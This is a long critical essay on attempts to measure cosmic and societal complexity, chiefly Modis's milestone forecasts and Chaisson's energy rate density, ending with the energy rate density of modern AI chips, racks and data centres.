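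The last row has no measured value, because nobody can calculate what AI added until the next milestone arrives. Modis fits the bell to the first 13 milestones and reads off the value for the fourteenth. The formula is

complexity added = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀))) (1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

where x is the milestone number, x₀ the position of the peak, α the steepness and M the total complexity that will ever accumulate. His best fit has α = 0.7907, M = 0.1945 and x₀ = 13.75. Modis lists a value of 0.035 for AI. One divided by 0.035 is about 29 years, and 29 years after 2023 is 2052. The same arithmetic puts the later milestones in 2092, 2163 and 2310. (The parameters he prints actually give 0.038 for AI, which would bring the next milestone forward to 2049.) When he uses only the 56 events that appear at least twice in his data, he gets 2050.

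He suggests that the milestone around 2050 may combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He expects it to add less complexity than AI but more than nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor together. He recommends living more slowly so that people can enjoy a complex world for longer.

The peak at 13.75 lies beyond the last of the 13 measured points. Complexity, as Modis measures it, rises at every step from the control of fire to the Internet. He forecasts a decline because he chose a curve that must fall after its peak.

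There is a slight sign of a bend, since the gaps shrink by an average factor of 2.2 per step across the whole list but by only 1.25 and 1.6 in the last two steps. However, the gaps also shrank by only 1.4 and 1.5 at earlier steps, and each time they went back to shrinking faster. Modis says the milestones before the Renaissance barely affect the fit, which leaves five measured values to determine three parameters.

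The bend also depends on the date chosen for AI. Modis dates a milestone to when society began to feel its effects, and chooses 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Choosing 2012 instead, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, would put AI 17 years after the Internet. That gap would be shorter than the previous one by a factor of 2.6, a larger drop than average, and the hint of a bend would disappear.

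Modis considers AI to be the milestone he had forecast for about 2033, arriving ten years early. It came 28 years after the previous milestone instead of the forecast 38, which is not bad. But the 2002 forecast didn't name an event, and in his update he suggested a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He has since moved nanotechnology and bioengineering to the next milestone. With so much freedom to choose the milestone afterwards, it would have been hard for the forecast to fail outright.

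AI's early arrival also raised the complexity value assigned to the Internet milestone, even though nothing about the Internet of 1995 had changed. The value was 0.0265 in 2002 and is now 0.0357, about a third higher, because the gap after the milestone turned out shorter. The peak also moved, from around 1990 in the first study to around 2016 in the second, and each time it fell just after the last measured point.

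Modis borrows his theoretical reason for preferring the bell curve from the physicist Sean Carroll. Cream resting on black coffee is easy to describe, and so is the uniform brown mixture, but the swirls in between are hard to describe. As the cream mixes in, entropy keeps rising, while complexity rises and then falls. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, treats complexity as the rate at which entropy grows, though he concedes that this does not hold rigorously in every case. However, the cup is a poor model for society because it receives no new free energy, whereas society is an open system. Society's complexity might still peak, but the second law of thermodynamics gives no reason to expect that in this century.

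### A list that speeds up by itself

These plots depend little on what happened in history, as an invented list shows. Suppose somebody in 2026 picks one event from 10 billion years ago, one from 1 billion, one from 100 million, and so on down to one from ten years ago. Whatever the events are, they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

The first gap is 9 billion years, the next 900 million and the last 90 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the time between the event and 2026, so the rate is

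y = 1.11/(2026 − t)

This is a perfect hyperbola that goes to infinity in the year the author made the list. A list made the same way in 1500 would have produced a curve that goes to infinity in 1500.

The rule used to space the events also determines the constant C. If each event is half as old as the one before, instead of a tenth, C is 2. Korotayev's fit to Modis's list gave 2.05, so that value mostly shows how finely Modis divided the past. Korotayev remarks that the rate of evolution rises tenfold whenever the time to the singularity falls tenfold, and that this makes perfect sense to him, but the invented list has exactly the same property.

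The close fit is also less impressive than it looks. Each event on the list that Korotayev used is between one and a half and four times as old as the next, except for the last pair. Uneven spacing within these limits can change C by little more than a factor of two from one milestone to another, while the rates span about eight powers of ten. Any list spaced within these limits would therefore lie close to a hyperbola, which would account for more than 99% of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

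Modis's method tends to produce milestones that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. In both studies he sorted the dates into time buckets that get wider in a geometric progression further back, and in 2002 he chose the buckets so that each contained a single cluster of events. He used the peaks of the clusters as his milestones, so their spacing tends to follow that of the buckets. Modis noticed a similar problem in Sagan's calendar, where Sagan seemed to be listing one event per bucket.

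Real lists don't match the invented one exactly. Korotayev's dates for t* fall 20 to 30 years after Modis and Panov made their lists, because neither filled the last few years with milestones, and leaving out recent events pushes t* later. The exercise also doesn't rule out that history has sped up. Population figures, which don't depend on choosing which events matter, show acceleration until the 1970s. A milestone plot would look much the same whether or not the rest of history had accelerated.

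### Objections and replies

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, objected to Kurzweil's plot in a 2006 essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that because the axis measures time back from the present, a similar chart drawn in any earlier period would also have seemed to approach a singularity. Kurzweil had plotted 15 lists from different sources to counter the charge that he picked events to suit himself. Using several sources reduces the effect of one author's bias, but all 15 lists are measured back from roughly the same date.

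Korotayev relies on a similar defence. He says he had serious doubts about Panov's and Modis's work when he first saw it and still has many complaints about how they chose and dated their events. He changed his mind because their lists gave nearly the same formula, even though Panov and Modis did not know of each other's work and shared no sources.

Modis's and Panov's lists also disagree about which events were milestones. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and Korotayev himself calls the match between them really weak. If both lists reflected a real pattern in evolution, they should agree fairly well about which events belong to it. Two authors working shortly after 2000 would also get nearly the same formula if they spaced different events evenly on a logarithmic scale.

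In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated the same kind of date for human history, and Korotayev reports that he got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. The 1921 date is only 12 years after Adams was writing, which is consistent with a bias towards the present, but the 2025 date is close to Korotayev's own dates.

In a 2012 book chapter, Modis himself wrote that people remember recent events better than distant ones, and that this alone could explain the exponential pattern. He described being told that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook was. His 2025 list does include social media, in milestone 14.

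He now replies that the greatest milestones are likely to be remembered, and that his forecasts depend mostly on events since the Renaissance, which are too recent for people to have forgotten any that important. This is reasonable as far as forgetting is concerned, since nobody is likely to forget the printing press.

Grouping events into milestones is a bigger problem. Milestone 11 combines 19 events, including electricity, the telephone, cars, aeroplanes and the First World War. If the first public power stations, in 1882, and the first powered aeroplane flight, in 1903, were separate milestones, the 21-year gap would give electric power a complexity of 0.048, well above the Internet's 0.036. The highest point on the chart would then move back to the 1880s. Modis defends treating milestones as equally important as a simplification, arguing that each one reshaped what came after. In 2026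 he called the whole approach a heuristic indicator, not a precise measure. That description is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with a forecast as specific as 2052.

Other authors divide the past quite differently. *Continuously evolving to bridge significant gaps in our understanding of complexity* (LePoire, Korotayev and Grinin, 2024) describes one sequence with a scaling factor of about 4.67, taken from the mathematics of chaos, and another with a factor of about 15. Panov's factor is 2.67. The period from 4 billion years ago to ten years ago fits about 13 phases with a factor of 4.67, 7 with a factor of 15 and 20 with Panov's. LePoire and colleagues acknowledge that the field still needs better criteria for judging such sequences.

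### Measuring AI directly

Researchers can measure progress in AI without deciding which events were historic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both made by Anthropic. It had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Unlike Modis, METR can measure a new model without waiting for the next one, so a slowdown could show up within months. But the record is short, and by May 2026 METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Growth would be exponential, with no t*, if the doubling time stayed constant, and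 could fit a hyperbola if it kept shrinking. Two doubling times are too few to tell, and they don't show whether AI belongs on a list of milestones with the printing press.

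## How energy rate density is calculated and how well it ranks stars, organisms and societies

A list of milestones depends on somebody's opinion of which events matter. Chaisson starts instead from a quantity that anyone can calculate from the same data. Energy rate density is the power flowing through a system divided by the system's mass:

Φ = P/M

Chaisson measures energy rate density in ergs per second per gram. One watt is 10 million ergs per second, so one watt per kilogram is 10,000 ergs per second per gram. Energy rate densities below are in ergs per second per gram unless otherwise stated.

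The Sun gives off 3.84 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of 1.99 × 10³⁰ kilograms. Dividing the power by the mass gives 0.00019 watts per kilogram, or about 2 erg per second per gram.

An average adult uses 130 watts and weighs 65 kilograms, which gives an energy rate density of 2 watts per kilogram, or 20,000 ergs per second per gram. The brain uses 20 watts and weighs 1.35 kilograms, which gives about 15 watts per kilogram, or 150,000 ergs per second per gram.

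A person gives off about 10,000 times as much energy per gram as the Sun. The Sun is bright because it is enormous. Its hydrogen fuses so slowly that the supply in its core lasts about 11 billion years.

### From galaxies to industrial society

Chaisson has made the same calculation for dozens of systems. These are some of his figures from 2014:

| System | Energy rate density | Basis |
|---|---|---|
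| Milky Way | 0.1 | Measured light; mass inferred from motions, including dark matter |
| Sun | 2 | Measured light and mass |
| Earth's air and upper ocean | 75 | Measured sunlight; estimated mass of the layer |
| Plants, world average | 900 | Growth estimated from satellite data; estimated plant mass |
| Reptiles | 3,000 | Laboratory measurements of living species |
| Human body | 20,000 | Average food intake and body mass |
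| Mammals | 40,000 | Laboratory measurements of living species |
| Birds in flight | 90,000 | Measurements that may mix rest and activity |
| Farmers 10,000 years ago | 100,000 | Reconstruction from archaeology and anthropology |
| Human brain | 150,000 | Measured oxygen use and mass |
| World society today | 500,000 | Energy statistics; estimated mass of people |
| United States today | 2,000,000 | Energy statistics; estimated mass of people |

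Nobody can measure the metabolism of an extinct animal, so Chaisson plots the figures for living species at the date when their group first appeared. For example, he uses measurements of modern lizards to represent the reptiles of 320 million years ago. His figures for the young Milky Way and for early human societies are also reconstructions.

### Deciding what to count

Calculating energy rate density requires choosing which energy and mass to count. For the Earth, Chaisson divides the sunlight that the planet absorbs by the mass of the air and the top 30 metres of the ocean. Dividing by the mass of the whole planet would give about 0.0002, far below the Sun. He has a good reason to exclude the Earth's interior, because sunlight drives the weather but doesn't flow through the interior. But the ranking also depends on the 30-metre boundary. Including the whole ocean would give about 0.9,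 which is still below the Sun.

Dark matter gives off no light, so by the same reasoning Chaisson could leave it out of the galaxy's mass, but he includes it. Without it, the Milky Way would score about 0.3. His earlier paper, *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* (2011), gave the galaxy 0.5. The Milky Way ranks below the Sun in every version.

The result for plants depends on which energy is counted. Photosynthesis stores about 10²¹ ergs a second worldwide, and land plants have a mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ grams, which gives close to 900 ergs per second per gram. This counts only the energy that plants turn into sugar, around a thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface, whereas for the air and ocean Chaisson counted all the sunlight absorbed. Counting all the sunlight that falls on land would raise the figure for plants to roughly 200,000, above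 the human brain. Some of that light is useful to plants because it evaporates water from their leaves, which draws more up from the roots.

The choice of what mass to count matters most for human society. The world used about 19 trillion watts in 2014, and Chaisson divides this by the mass of 7.3 billion people. He leaves out buildings, roads and vehicles, comparing them to the dirt and tunnels of an ant colony. But unlike tunnels, engines, furnaces and power stations use fuel, and most of society's energy flows through them. Chaisson counts that energy without counting the mass of the machines that use it. Researchers at the Weizmann Institute estimated in 2020 that human-made objects weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Including them would lower society's energy rate density from 500,000 to about 170 erg per second per gram, below that of the average plant.

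Chaisson cites society's high score as a case where the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. That cannot be right if he counts the mass of every part that the energy flows through, because the score of the whole is then at most the average of its parts' scores, weighted by mass. In the body, for example, 1.35 kilograms of brain at 150,000 and 63.65 kilograms of everything else at about 17,000 average out at 20,000. A whole can never score higher than its highest-scoring part, however the parts are connected. This is awkward for a measure of complexity, because Chaisson defines complexity in terms of interconnected parts.

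### Has it risen over cosmic time?

Chaisson claims that energy rate density tracks complexity, has risen over the history of the universe, and helps to drive evolution. Each claim needs its own evidence, because energy rate density could rise for billions of years without being closely related to complexity, and it could track complexity without causing it.

The 2011 paper lists six systems from oldest to youngest: the Milky Way, the Sun, the Earth's outer layers, plants, animals and human society. Each has a higher energy rate density than the one before. Six items can be ordered in 720 ways, so a perfect match would be unlikely by chance. But Chaisson chose the six systems, and with other choices energy rate density no longer rises at every step.

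In the same paper, for example, Chaisson calculates that a star ten times as massive as the Sun reaches an energy rate density of 600 while it fuses hydrogen, 1,800 with helium, 2,600 with carbon and 4,000 with oxygen. Astronomers think that many of the first stars were at least this massive. If so, the universe contained systems with values in the hundreds or thousands more than 13 billion years ago, higher than the Earth's climate and in some cases higher than the average plant or reptile today. These figures also contradict his later statement that living things outrank stars and galaxies without exception.

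A 2013 review in *Science* called energy rate density a "fine candidate" for a trend that data could document. That is fair if researchers set rules for choosing the systems beforehand. Even then, the data would show a trend in power per gram, which may or may not amount to a trend in complexity.

### Cosmic expansion and the driver claim

Energy flows only from hotter places to colder ones. The Earth absorbs sunlight and sends the same amount of energy back into space as infrared light, in about 20 times as many photons. If radiation filled space until everything was at the same temperature, the flow would stop, and so would weather and life. Chaisson argues that the expansion of the universe prevents this and is therefore the prime mover behind all later energy flows.

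He is partly right. When the first atoms formed, the radiation left over from the Big Bang was at about 3,000 degrees, and expansion has since cooled it to less than three degrees above absolute zero. But the night sky is dark mainly because stars haven't been shining long enough to fill space with light. The Moon also has the same cold sky as the Earth, so the cold sky can't explain why life became complex on Earth and never appeared on the Moon.

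Chaisson writes that "energy is the cause, complexity is the effect", though he also says that energy flow is probably only partly responsible for the advance of life. He proposes that every system has an optimal range of energy flow and fails outside it. A cloud of gas with too little energy never ignites as a star, and a star with too much explodes. He thinks a mutation that lets an organism use energy better gives it an advantage, so natural selection tends to push energy use up.

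Flowering plants are among his best examples. They appeared about 125 million years ago, grew faster and needed more nutrients than conifers and their relatives, and have since crowded them out. There are now about 350,000 species of flowering plants and only about 1,000 in the older group. He estimates that flowering plants have an average energy rate density of about 7,000, compared with 5,000 for the older group.

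Natural selection seems to favour high energy use in some places and low energy use in others. Cacti grow slowly in dry places and are among the least efficient plants at using sunlight. Cold-blooded animals use roughly a tenth as much energy per gram as warm-blooded ones, yet Chaisson acknowledges that they are far more abundant, both in species and in individuals.

He can reply that a cactus has a low optimum and a mouse a high one. But if survival is the only evidence that an organism's energy flow is optimal, the claim that organisms with optimal flows survive is true by definition. To test the claim, a biologist would have to state the optimum for a species first and then see what happens to members above and below it.

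Biologists have tested a narrower idea, the expensive-brain hypothesis, which holds that a lineage can evolve a relatively large brain only if it takes in more energy or diverts some from other organs, such as the gut. Chaisson reports that among about 550 mammal species, those with larger brains for their size tend to have higher metabolic rates. This supports the view that energy limits brain size, but it doesn't show that energy drives the evolution of larger brains.

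### The ranking inside biology

Living things offer the best test of whether energy rate density tracks complexity, because biologists have measured thousands of species in similar ways.

The first problem is that energy rate density depends on body size. Among mammals, Chaisson notes, energy use per gram falls as body mass rises, roughly in proportion to mass to the power of −0.2. A 20-gram mouse therefore uses about six times as much energy per gram as a 200-kilogram lion, which is 10,000 times as heavy, but few people would call the mouse six times as complex. Biologists disagree about the exact exponent and its cause. The leading explanations involve geometry, such as how fast a body loses heat through its surface and how blood vessels branch.

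Chaisson defends ranking birds above people by arguing that flying is a more complex function than most of what people do on the ground. A person riding a bicycle reaches 200,000, above his average for birds in flight, which he explains by saying that birds can't ride bicycles. In each case he looks at the number and then finds a complex activity to explain it, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against his argument.

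Energy rate density also ranks the body's organs in the wrong order. Of the 130 watts that an adult uses, Chaisson assigns 15 to the heart and 8 to the kidneys. The heart weighs about 300 grams, as do the two kidneys together, so the heart's energy rate density is about 500,000 erg/s/g and the kidneys' is about 270,000. Both values are higher than the brain's, and the heart's equals that of human society. Chaisson says that hearts and digestive tracts are about as complex as brains because people die without them, but people also die without a working heart valve, which is a few flaps of tissue.

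Bacteria pose the biggest problem for ranking organisms by energy rate density. *Mean mass-specific metabolic rates are strikingly similar across life's major domains* (Makarieva, Gorshkov and colleagues, 2008) compared 3,006 species, from bacteria to elephants and from algae to saplings. Their body masses varied by a factor of more than 10²⁰, but the average resting metabolic rates of the major groups all fell between 0.3 and 9 watts per kilogram, or 3,000 and 90,000 erg per second per gram. According to *Mass-specific metabolic rates q across life*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, the researchers used the lowest value when a species had several, which helps exclude bursts of activity.

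Some bacteria rank above the bottom of this range. *Energetics of the smallest* (Makarieva, Gorshkov and Li, 2005) covered 80 species of single-celled organisms without a nucleus and found that cells that weren't growing used about as much energy per gram as mammals at rest. *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components* (2023) reports that the parts of the living world with the highest and lowest energy use per gram consist almost entirely of microbes.

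Makarieva and colleagues interpret the narrow range as evidence that life has a metabolic optimum. This supports Chaisson's idea that living things need an optimal flow of energy, but it weakens his case for using that flow to rank their complexity if bacteria and mammals share much the same range. It also weakens the claim that energy rate density rose as life evolved, because bacteria were among the first living things.

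### A candle and a bomb

Simple systems can score very high. A 50-gram candle that burns six grams of wax an hour gives off about 70 watts, so its energy rate density is 1,400 watts per kilogram, or 14 million erg per second per gram. That is more than 90 times the figure for the human brain and 28 times the figure for society. If only the glowing gas is counted, and the flame is a cubic centimetre weighing about a quarter of a milligram, the result is nearly 3 trillion.

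An explosion has an even higher energy rate density. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4 million joules in roughly a hundred-thousandth of a second, which is about 4 × 10¹⁵ erg per second per gram.

Chaisson can exclude the bomb because an explosion destroys the system and so falls outside any optimal range. The candle is harder to exclude. Its flame draws in fresh air, keeps its shape and burns steadily for hours, and burning is what a candle normally does. It consumes its own fuel, but so does the Sun. Excluding the candle as too simple would require judging its complexity without energy rate density, which was meant to measure complexity.

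### Solis's re-examination

The most detailed critique is *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric* (2023) by Ken Solis, the physician who also examined Christian's thresholds. Solis goes through the examples in Chaisson's 2001 book *Cosmic Evolution*. He admires the book and thinks Big Historians should still read it, but finds five faults with the measure.

Solis first examines what Chaisson counts as complex. He collects seven common features of complex systems from textbooks, such as many interacting parts, constant change, the ability to adapt and behaviour that can't be predicted from the parts alone. He suggests that a complex system should have at least five of them, which rules out cars, aircraft and computer chips. Using a term from medical testing, he calculates that Chaisson's definition has a specificity of only 20%, because it correctly excludes one of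 five things that aren't complex systems. This percentage deserves little weight because Solis chose and judged the five items himself, and a machine with thousands of interacting parts is complex in the ordinary sense of the word.

Solis's next point is stronger. He says that when Chaisson ranks galaxies below the Sun and then describes them as among the least complex physical systems, Chaisson is using energy rate density as the only evidence for the complexity it is supposed to measure. Doctors have to check a new test for heart attacks against established tests, because it will look perfect if its own result is the only evidence that a patient had one. A galaxy contains stars, planets, gas clouds and black holes, so most people would expect it to be more complex than any one of them. Solis partly defends the measure by pointing out that most stars are red dwarfs, which score about 0.1,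 so a galaxy at 0.5 would outrank a typical star. But Chaisson now uses a figure of 0.1 for the Milky Way, which would make the two tie.

Solis also objects that Chaisson shifts from measuring systems to measuring structures and activities. The book ranks hay, softwood, hardwood and coal by the heat they release when burned, as a sign of how ordered they are. But natural gas, a disordered gas made mostly of the five-atom molecule methane, releases about twice as much heat per gram as the best coal. Similarly, cycling uses more energy than sewing because it involves the large leg muscles, but sewing needs finer control of the fingers. Solis finds estimates of 65 to 125 kilocalories an hour for sewing by hand, while Chaisson's source implies about 515, as much as chopping wood.

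Another fault is that the measure counts wasted energy. Chaisson's argument is about free energy, the part that can do work, but Solis points out that his figures are for total energy, as the book admits. If two refrigerators weigh the same and keep food equally cold, but one is badly insulated and uses twice as much electricity, that one scores twice as high. An organism that evolved to do the same things with less energy would appear to have become simpler.

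Finally, Solis argues that living things vary in too many ways for one number to rank them reliably. He takes several examples from Chaisson's book. The soil bacterium *Azotobacter* can reach 10 million, the gut bacterium *E. coli* 1 million and the single-celled paramecium 10,000, while the average plant scores 900 and a cyclist about 100,000. Some bacteria in poor environments score about 1, less than the Sun. Chaisson says *Azotobacter* scores high because it goes dormant when food is scarce. Solis replies that *E. coli* and paramecia don't form spores, and that plants also lie dormant as seeds.

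He concludes that these examples at worst make the measure unreliable for living things, and at best mean that researchers would need far more data to see whether it works on average, much as medical researchers study thousands of patients to find an effect that individual differences would hide. Solis suspects that energy rate density rises, on average, from stars to bacteria to many-celled life. The comparison by Makarieva and colleagues supports a rise from stars to bacteria but gives little reason to expect much of one from bacteria to many-celled life.

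### Whether Chaisson's answers save the measure

In 2014, Chaisson answered several of these objections, which earlier critics had raised. One answer is that his figures are averages for broad classes, so one unusual species proves little. That is a reasonable reply to the objection about the mouse and the lion, but not to the one about bacteria, because Makarieva and colleagues compared the averages of whole groups.

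Chaisson also says that systems should be compared in the same state. A horse's energy rate density is about 8,000 at rest and 500,000 at full effort, a roughly 60-fold difference, which is wider than the 30-fold range among the major groups of life. The rule is therefore essential, but Chaisson doesn't always follow it. His summary compares birds in flight with an average of 40,000 for mammals, which he gives as a resting value. He says murres, a kind of seabird, use about 30,000 at rest, and that this is more representative of birds in general. On that figure, birds would rank slightly below mammals.

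A like-for-like comparison does support Chaisson's case. He cites laboratory measurements of sustained activity in 50 vertebrate species, in which reptiles averaged 9,000, mammals 56,000 and birds 78,000. The large difference is between cold-blooded and warm-blooded animals. Chaisson argues that controlling body temperature is a complicated task that reptiles can't manage, and this is one case where more energy plausibly does go with more complexity.

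His third answer is that each kind of system has an optimal range of energy rate density. This excludes bombs and exploding stars, and it would be a powerful idea if he set the limits for each kind of system in advance. But he mostly infers the range from existing systems, so a new system with a value outside the range would widen it.

Chaisson says outliers are to be expected in an imperfect universe and that no useful research could explain every one. He is right that a few exceptions don't refute a general trend, just as one thin basketball player doesn't change the fact that taller people tend to weigh more. But researchers showed this by measuring both height and weight in large samples and calculating how closely they go together, whereas Chaisson has measured energy rate density but not complexity. Bacteria are also too common to count as rare exceptions, since they and similar microbes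 were the only living things on Earth for much of the history of life.

These answers protect the measure mostly by making it vaguer. Very broad comparisons could still disprove it. Chaisson would have had to give it up if most stars used more energy per gram than most animals, but they use less. For finer comparisons, he has so many ways to explain a bad result that a good one provides little support. He accepts part of this, saying that current data show no strong link between energy rate density and evolution among individual kinds of animals.

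A better test would use an independent ranking of complexity. Biologists, astronomers and engineers could rank a hundred systems without seeing the energy figures, under rules agreed beforehand about mass, activity and boundaries. Researchers could then check how well this ranking matched the ranking by energy rate density, first across all the systems and then among living things alone. The match might well be good for the full list and poor for living things.

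### Functional information

A second measure could provide the comparison that Solis asks for. Functional information, which the biologist Jack Szostak proposed in 2003, depends on how rare it is for something to work. Its formula is

I = −log₂ F

where F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform a chosen function at least as well as the one in question. A lock with four digits has 10,000 combinations. If only one opens it, F is 1/10,000 and the combination carries about 13.3 bits of functional information. If the lock is faulty and ten combinations open it, the figure drops to about 10 bits.

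In 2023 the astrobiologist Michael Wong, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues used this idea to propose a law of nature. They argued that functional information increases in any system that can take many arrangements, if some process selects among them for a function. The function can be as simple as lasting a long time, so they apply the law to minerals and stars as well as to life. Like Chaisson, they want one account of evolution for the whole universe, but they base theirs on selection rather than energy.

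Functional information avoids some of the problems with energy rate density. A bigger fire doesn't score higher just because it burns faster, and a refrigerator doesn't score higher for wasting electricity. Functional information also depends on how parts fit together, because scrambling the parts usually stops a thing from working.

F is difficult to find. Chemists can estimate it for short strands of RNA, a relative of DNA, by making trillions of random strands and seeing how many do a particular job. In 2004 Szostak's laboratory compared 11 RNA structures that bind to a small molecule called GTP. Binding ten times as tightly took about ten more bits, which means that the better structures were about a thousand times rarer. Nobody can do the same for a brain, because that would mean listing all the ways to arrange its cells and working out what fraction of them could think. The answer also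 depends on which function is chosen, so a brick has a different value as part of a wall than as a doorstop.

Chaisson's energy rate density is much easier to calculate than functional information for a star, a mouse or a city, which is its main advantage. But the two measures can disagree completely where functional information has been estimated. An RNA strand that has settled into place around its target has no energy flowing through it, so its energy rate density is zero, however rare its structure. In 2024 Hazen and Wong estimated the functional information of the Earth's minerals at nine stages in the planet's history by comparing the chemical formulas that occur with all those that could. They found an increase at every stage, but an ordinary rock's energy rate density is close to zero throughout.

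## What energy rate density says about computers and AI

Chaisson calculates the energy rate density of machines as he does for stars and animals, by dividing the power they use by their mass. The values below, in ergs per second per gram, come from *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (Chaisson, 2012) and *Future Evolution* (Chaisson, 2013).

| Machine | Period | Energy rate density |
|---|---|---|
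| Otto's coal-fired engine | 1878 | 40,000 |
| Daimler's petrol engine | 1899 | 220,000 |
| ENIAC, a room-sized computer | 1940s | 64,000 |
| UNIVAC computer | 1950s | 95,000 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer | 1970s | 320,000 |
| Desktop computer | 1990 | 200,000 |
| MacBook laptop | Around 2010 | 280,000 |
| Titan supercomputer | 2012 | At least 500,000 |
| Average car | Around 2010 | 1 million |
| Boeing 747-400 | Around 2010 | 27 million |
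| F-35 fighter | Around 2010 | 82 million |

Most of these computers score somewhat higher than the human brain, which scores 150,000, and aircraft score far higher than both. Chaisson accepts this ranking. He says that modern aircraft contain computers and many other advanced parts, and that computers are not amazing enough to fly on their own. But he estimates a fighter's power from its thrust, at 500 watts per newton, so its score is proportional to its thrust-to-weight ratio. Removing the radar and computers would make the aircraft lighter and raise its score.

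Some of the inputs are also doubtful. Chaisson assumes that a car driven six hours a day burns a million kilocalories of petrol, which is more than 120 litres. A typical car burns perhaps 5 litres a day. Averaged over 24 hours, 5 litres gives a 1.6-tonne car an energy rate density of about 12,000, lower than its driver's. For the 747 he gives 110 megawatts and 180 tonnes, which gives 6 million. His figure of 27 million makes sense only if each of the four engines supplies about 110 megawatts.

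Chaisson suggests that the rise in computers' energy rate density parallels Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years, and may be the reason for it, but his figures don't support this. The Intel 8080 chip of the 1970s had 6,000 transistors, and the most advanced chip he mentions has hundreds of millions. Over roughly the same period, energy rate density fell slightly from the Cray-1 to the laptop, although he considers the laptop about as capable as the early supercomputers.

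### What Chaisson expects next

Chaisson concludes that some machines are already more complex than the people who built them. He doesn't claim that they are more intelligent, because he says energy rate density is a measure of complexity, "not necessarily of intelligence". In 2012 he thought it inevitable that new forms of complexity would supplant humanity as the most complex system known, but a year later he wrote only that some of them perhaps would.

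He thinks a technological singularity is real and approaching, but no more fundamental than the origin of life or of language. He says his data can't show whether machines will merge with people, overwhelm them or live alongside them. He finds coexistence plausible because galaxies still exist alongside stars, and plants alongside animals. But he also says that most complex systems have gone extinct, with "few winners and mostly losers", so his examples of coexistence aren't much reassurance.

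His evidence that culture is accelerating is a graph of the scores of societies and machines, with logarithmic scales on both axes. He reads its straight lines as exponential growth, the same mistake Kurzweil made with his plot of milestones.

He then adds the two lines together and finds faster-than-exponential growth. But energy rate densities can't be added, because the value for a whole is never higher than the highest value among its parts. Chaisson himself thinks the values for engines, aircraft and perhaps society as a whole are already levelling off.

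Chaisson also describes a coming "Life Era", in which technological life gains control over matter. He marks its beginning as the time when energy rate density rose above the energy density of matter. He acknowledges that the two quantities have different units. Neither can therefore be larger than the other, and switching from grams to kilograms would change the date when their numerical values cross.

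### Scoring a chip, a rack and a data centre

Chaisson wrote before the present boom in AI, but anyone can apply his formula to newer hardware. NVIDIA, whose processors run many of the largest AI models, presented its Rubin processor at an industry conference (ServeTheHome, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). Rubin's power is 1,800 to 2,300 watts, depending on the setting, according to AgentWiki's *nvidia vera rubin*, a secondary source. Its two main pieces of silicon are each roughly 8.6 square centimetres, about the largest area that chipmaking machines can print at once.

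A standard silicon wafer is 0.775 millimetres thick and silicon weighs 2.33 grams per cubic centimetre, so the two pieces weigh about 3.1 grams. At the higher power setting, the calculation is

2,300 watts / 0.0031 kilograms ≈ 740,000 watts per kilogram

or about 7 billion ergs per second per gram. This is somewhat too high because it leaves out the mass of the memory chips and other small pieces of silicon that share the power. NVIDIA's older H100 processor, with 700 watts and about 1.5 grams of silicon, comes to about 5 billion.

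Processors sit in racks, cabinets that also hold memory, cables, power supplies and cooling. 3DTested's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* puts the power draw of racks from the previous generation, Blackwell, at up to 120 kilowatts. One of these racks weighs about 1,360 kilograms, so at 120 kilowatts its energy rate density is about 900,000 erg per second per gram.

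NVIDIA describes a design for a whole data centre with 40,000 Rubin processors and 100 megawatts of power. The mass depends mostly on the building. If the building and everything in it weigh 30,000 tonnes, which is only a plausible guess, the energy rate density is about 33,000 erg per second per gram.

| What counts as the system | Power | Mass | Energy rate density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main silicon of a Rubin processor | 2.3 kilowatts | 3.1 grams | 7 billion |
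| Blackwell rack | 120 kilowatts | 1,360 kilograms | 900,000 |
| Human brain | 20 watts | 1.35 kilograms | 150,000 |
| Data centre with its building | 100 megawatts | 30,000 tonnes (assumed) | 33,000 |
| Human body | 130 watts | 65 kilograms | 20,000 |

The chip's energy rate density is about 50,000 times the brain's and the rack's is six times the brain's, but the data centre's is less than a quarter of the brain's. Moving the boundary from the chip to the rack lowers the result by a factor of about 8,000, which is a bigger difference than Chaisson finds between the Sun and a reptile.

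Comparing a data centre with a brain and the body that feeds and cools it is fairer than comparing a chip with a brain alone, and it gives two nearly equal scores. The chip and the brain both do the computing, but the brain has its own blood vessels and supporting cells, while a bare chip has no cooling and would overheat within seconds.

Chaisson's own practice doesn't settle which mass to count. For human society, he counts only the mass of the people. Treating the 100-megawatt data centre the same way would mean counting only the silicon, which gives about 8 billion. But for computers he includes the cabinet or case, which gives about 900,000 for a rack.

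Chaisson seems to have used a narrower boundary in the past. A table in Kevin Kelly's Technium blog post *From Slumber to the Fires of Computation*, which credits Chaisson's 2001 book, gives 10 billion for the Intel 8080 and 100 billion for a Pentium. The first Pentiums used around 15 watts and had about 0.4 grams of silicon, which works out at only about 400 million. The higher figure may count only the thin surface layer that holds the transistors. For Rubin, counting only a layer one micrometre thick would give nearly 6 trillion.

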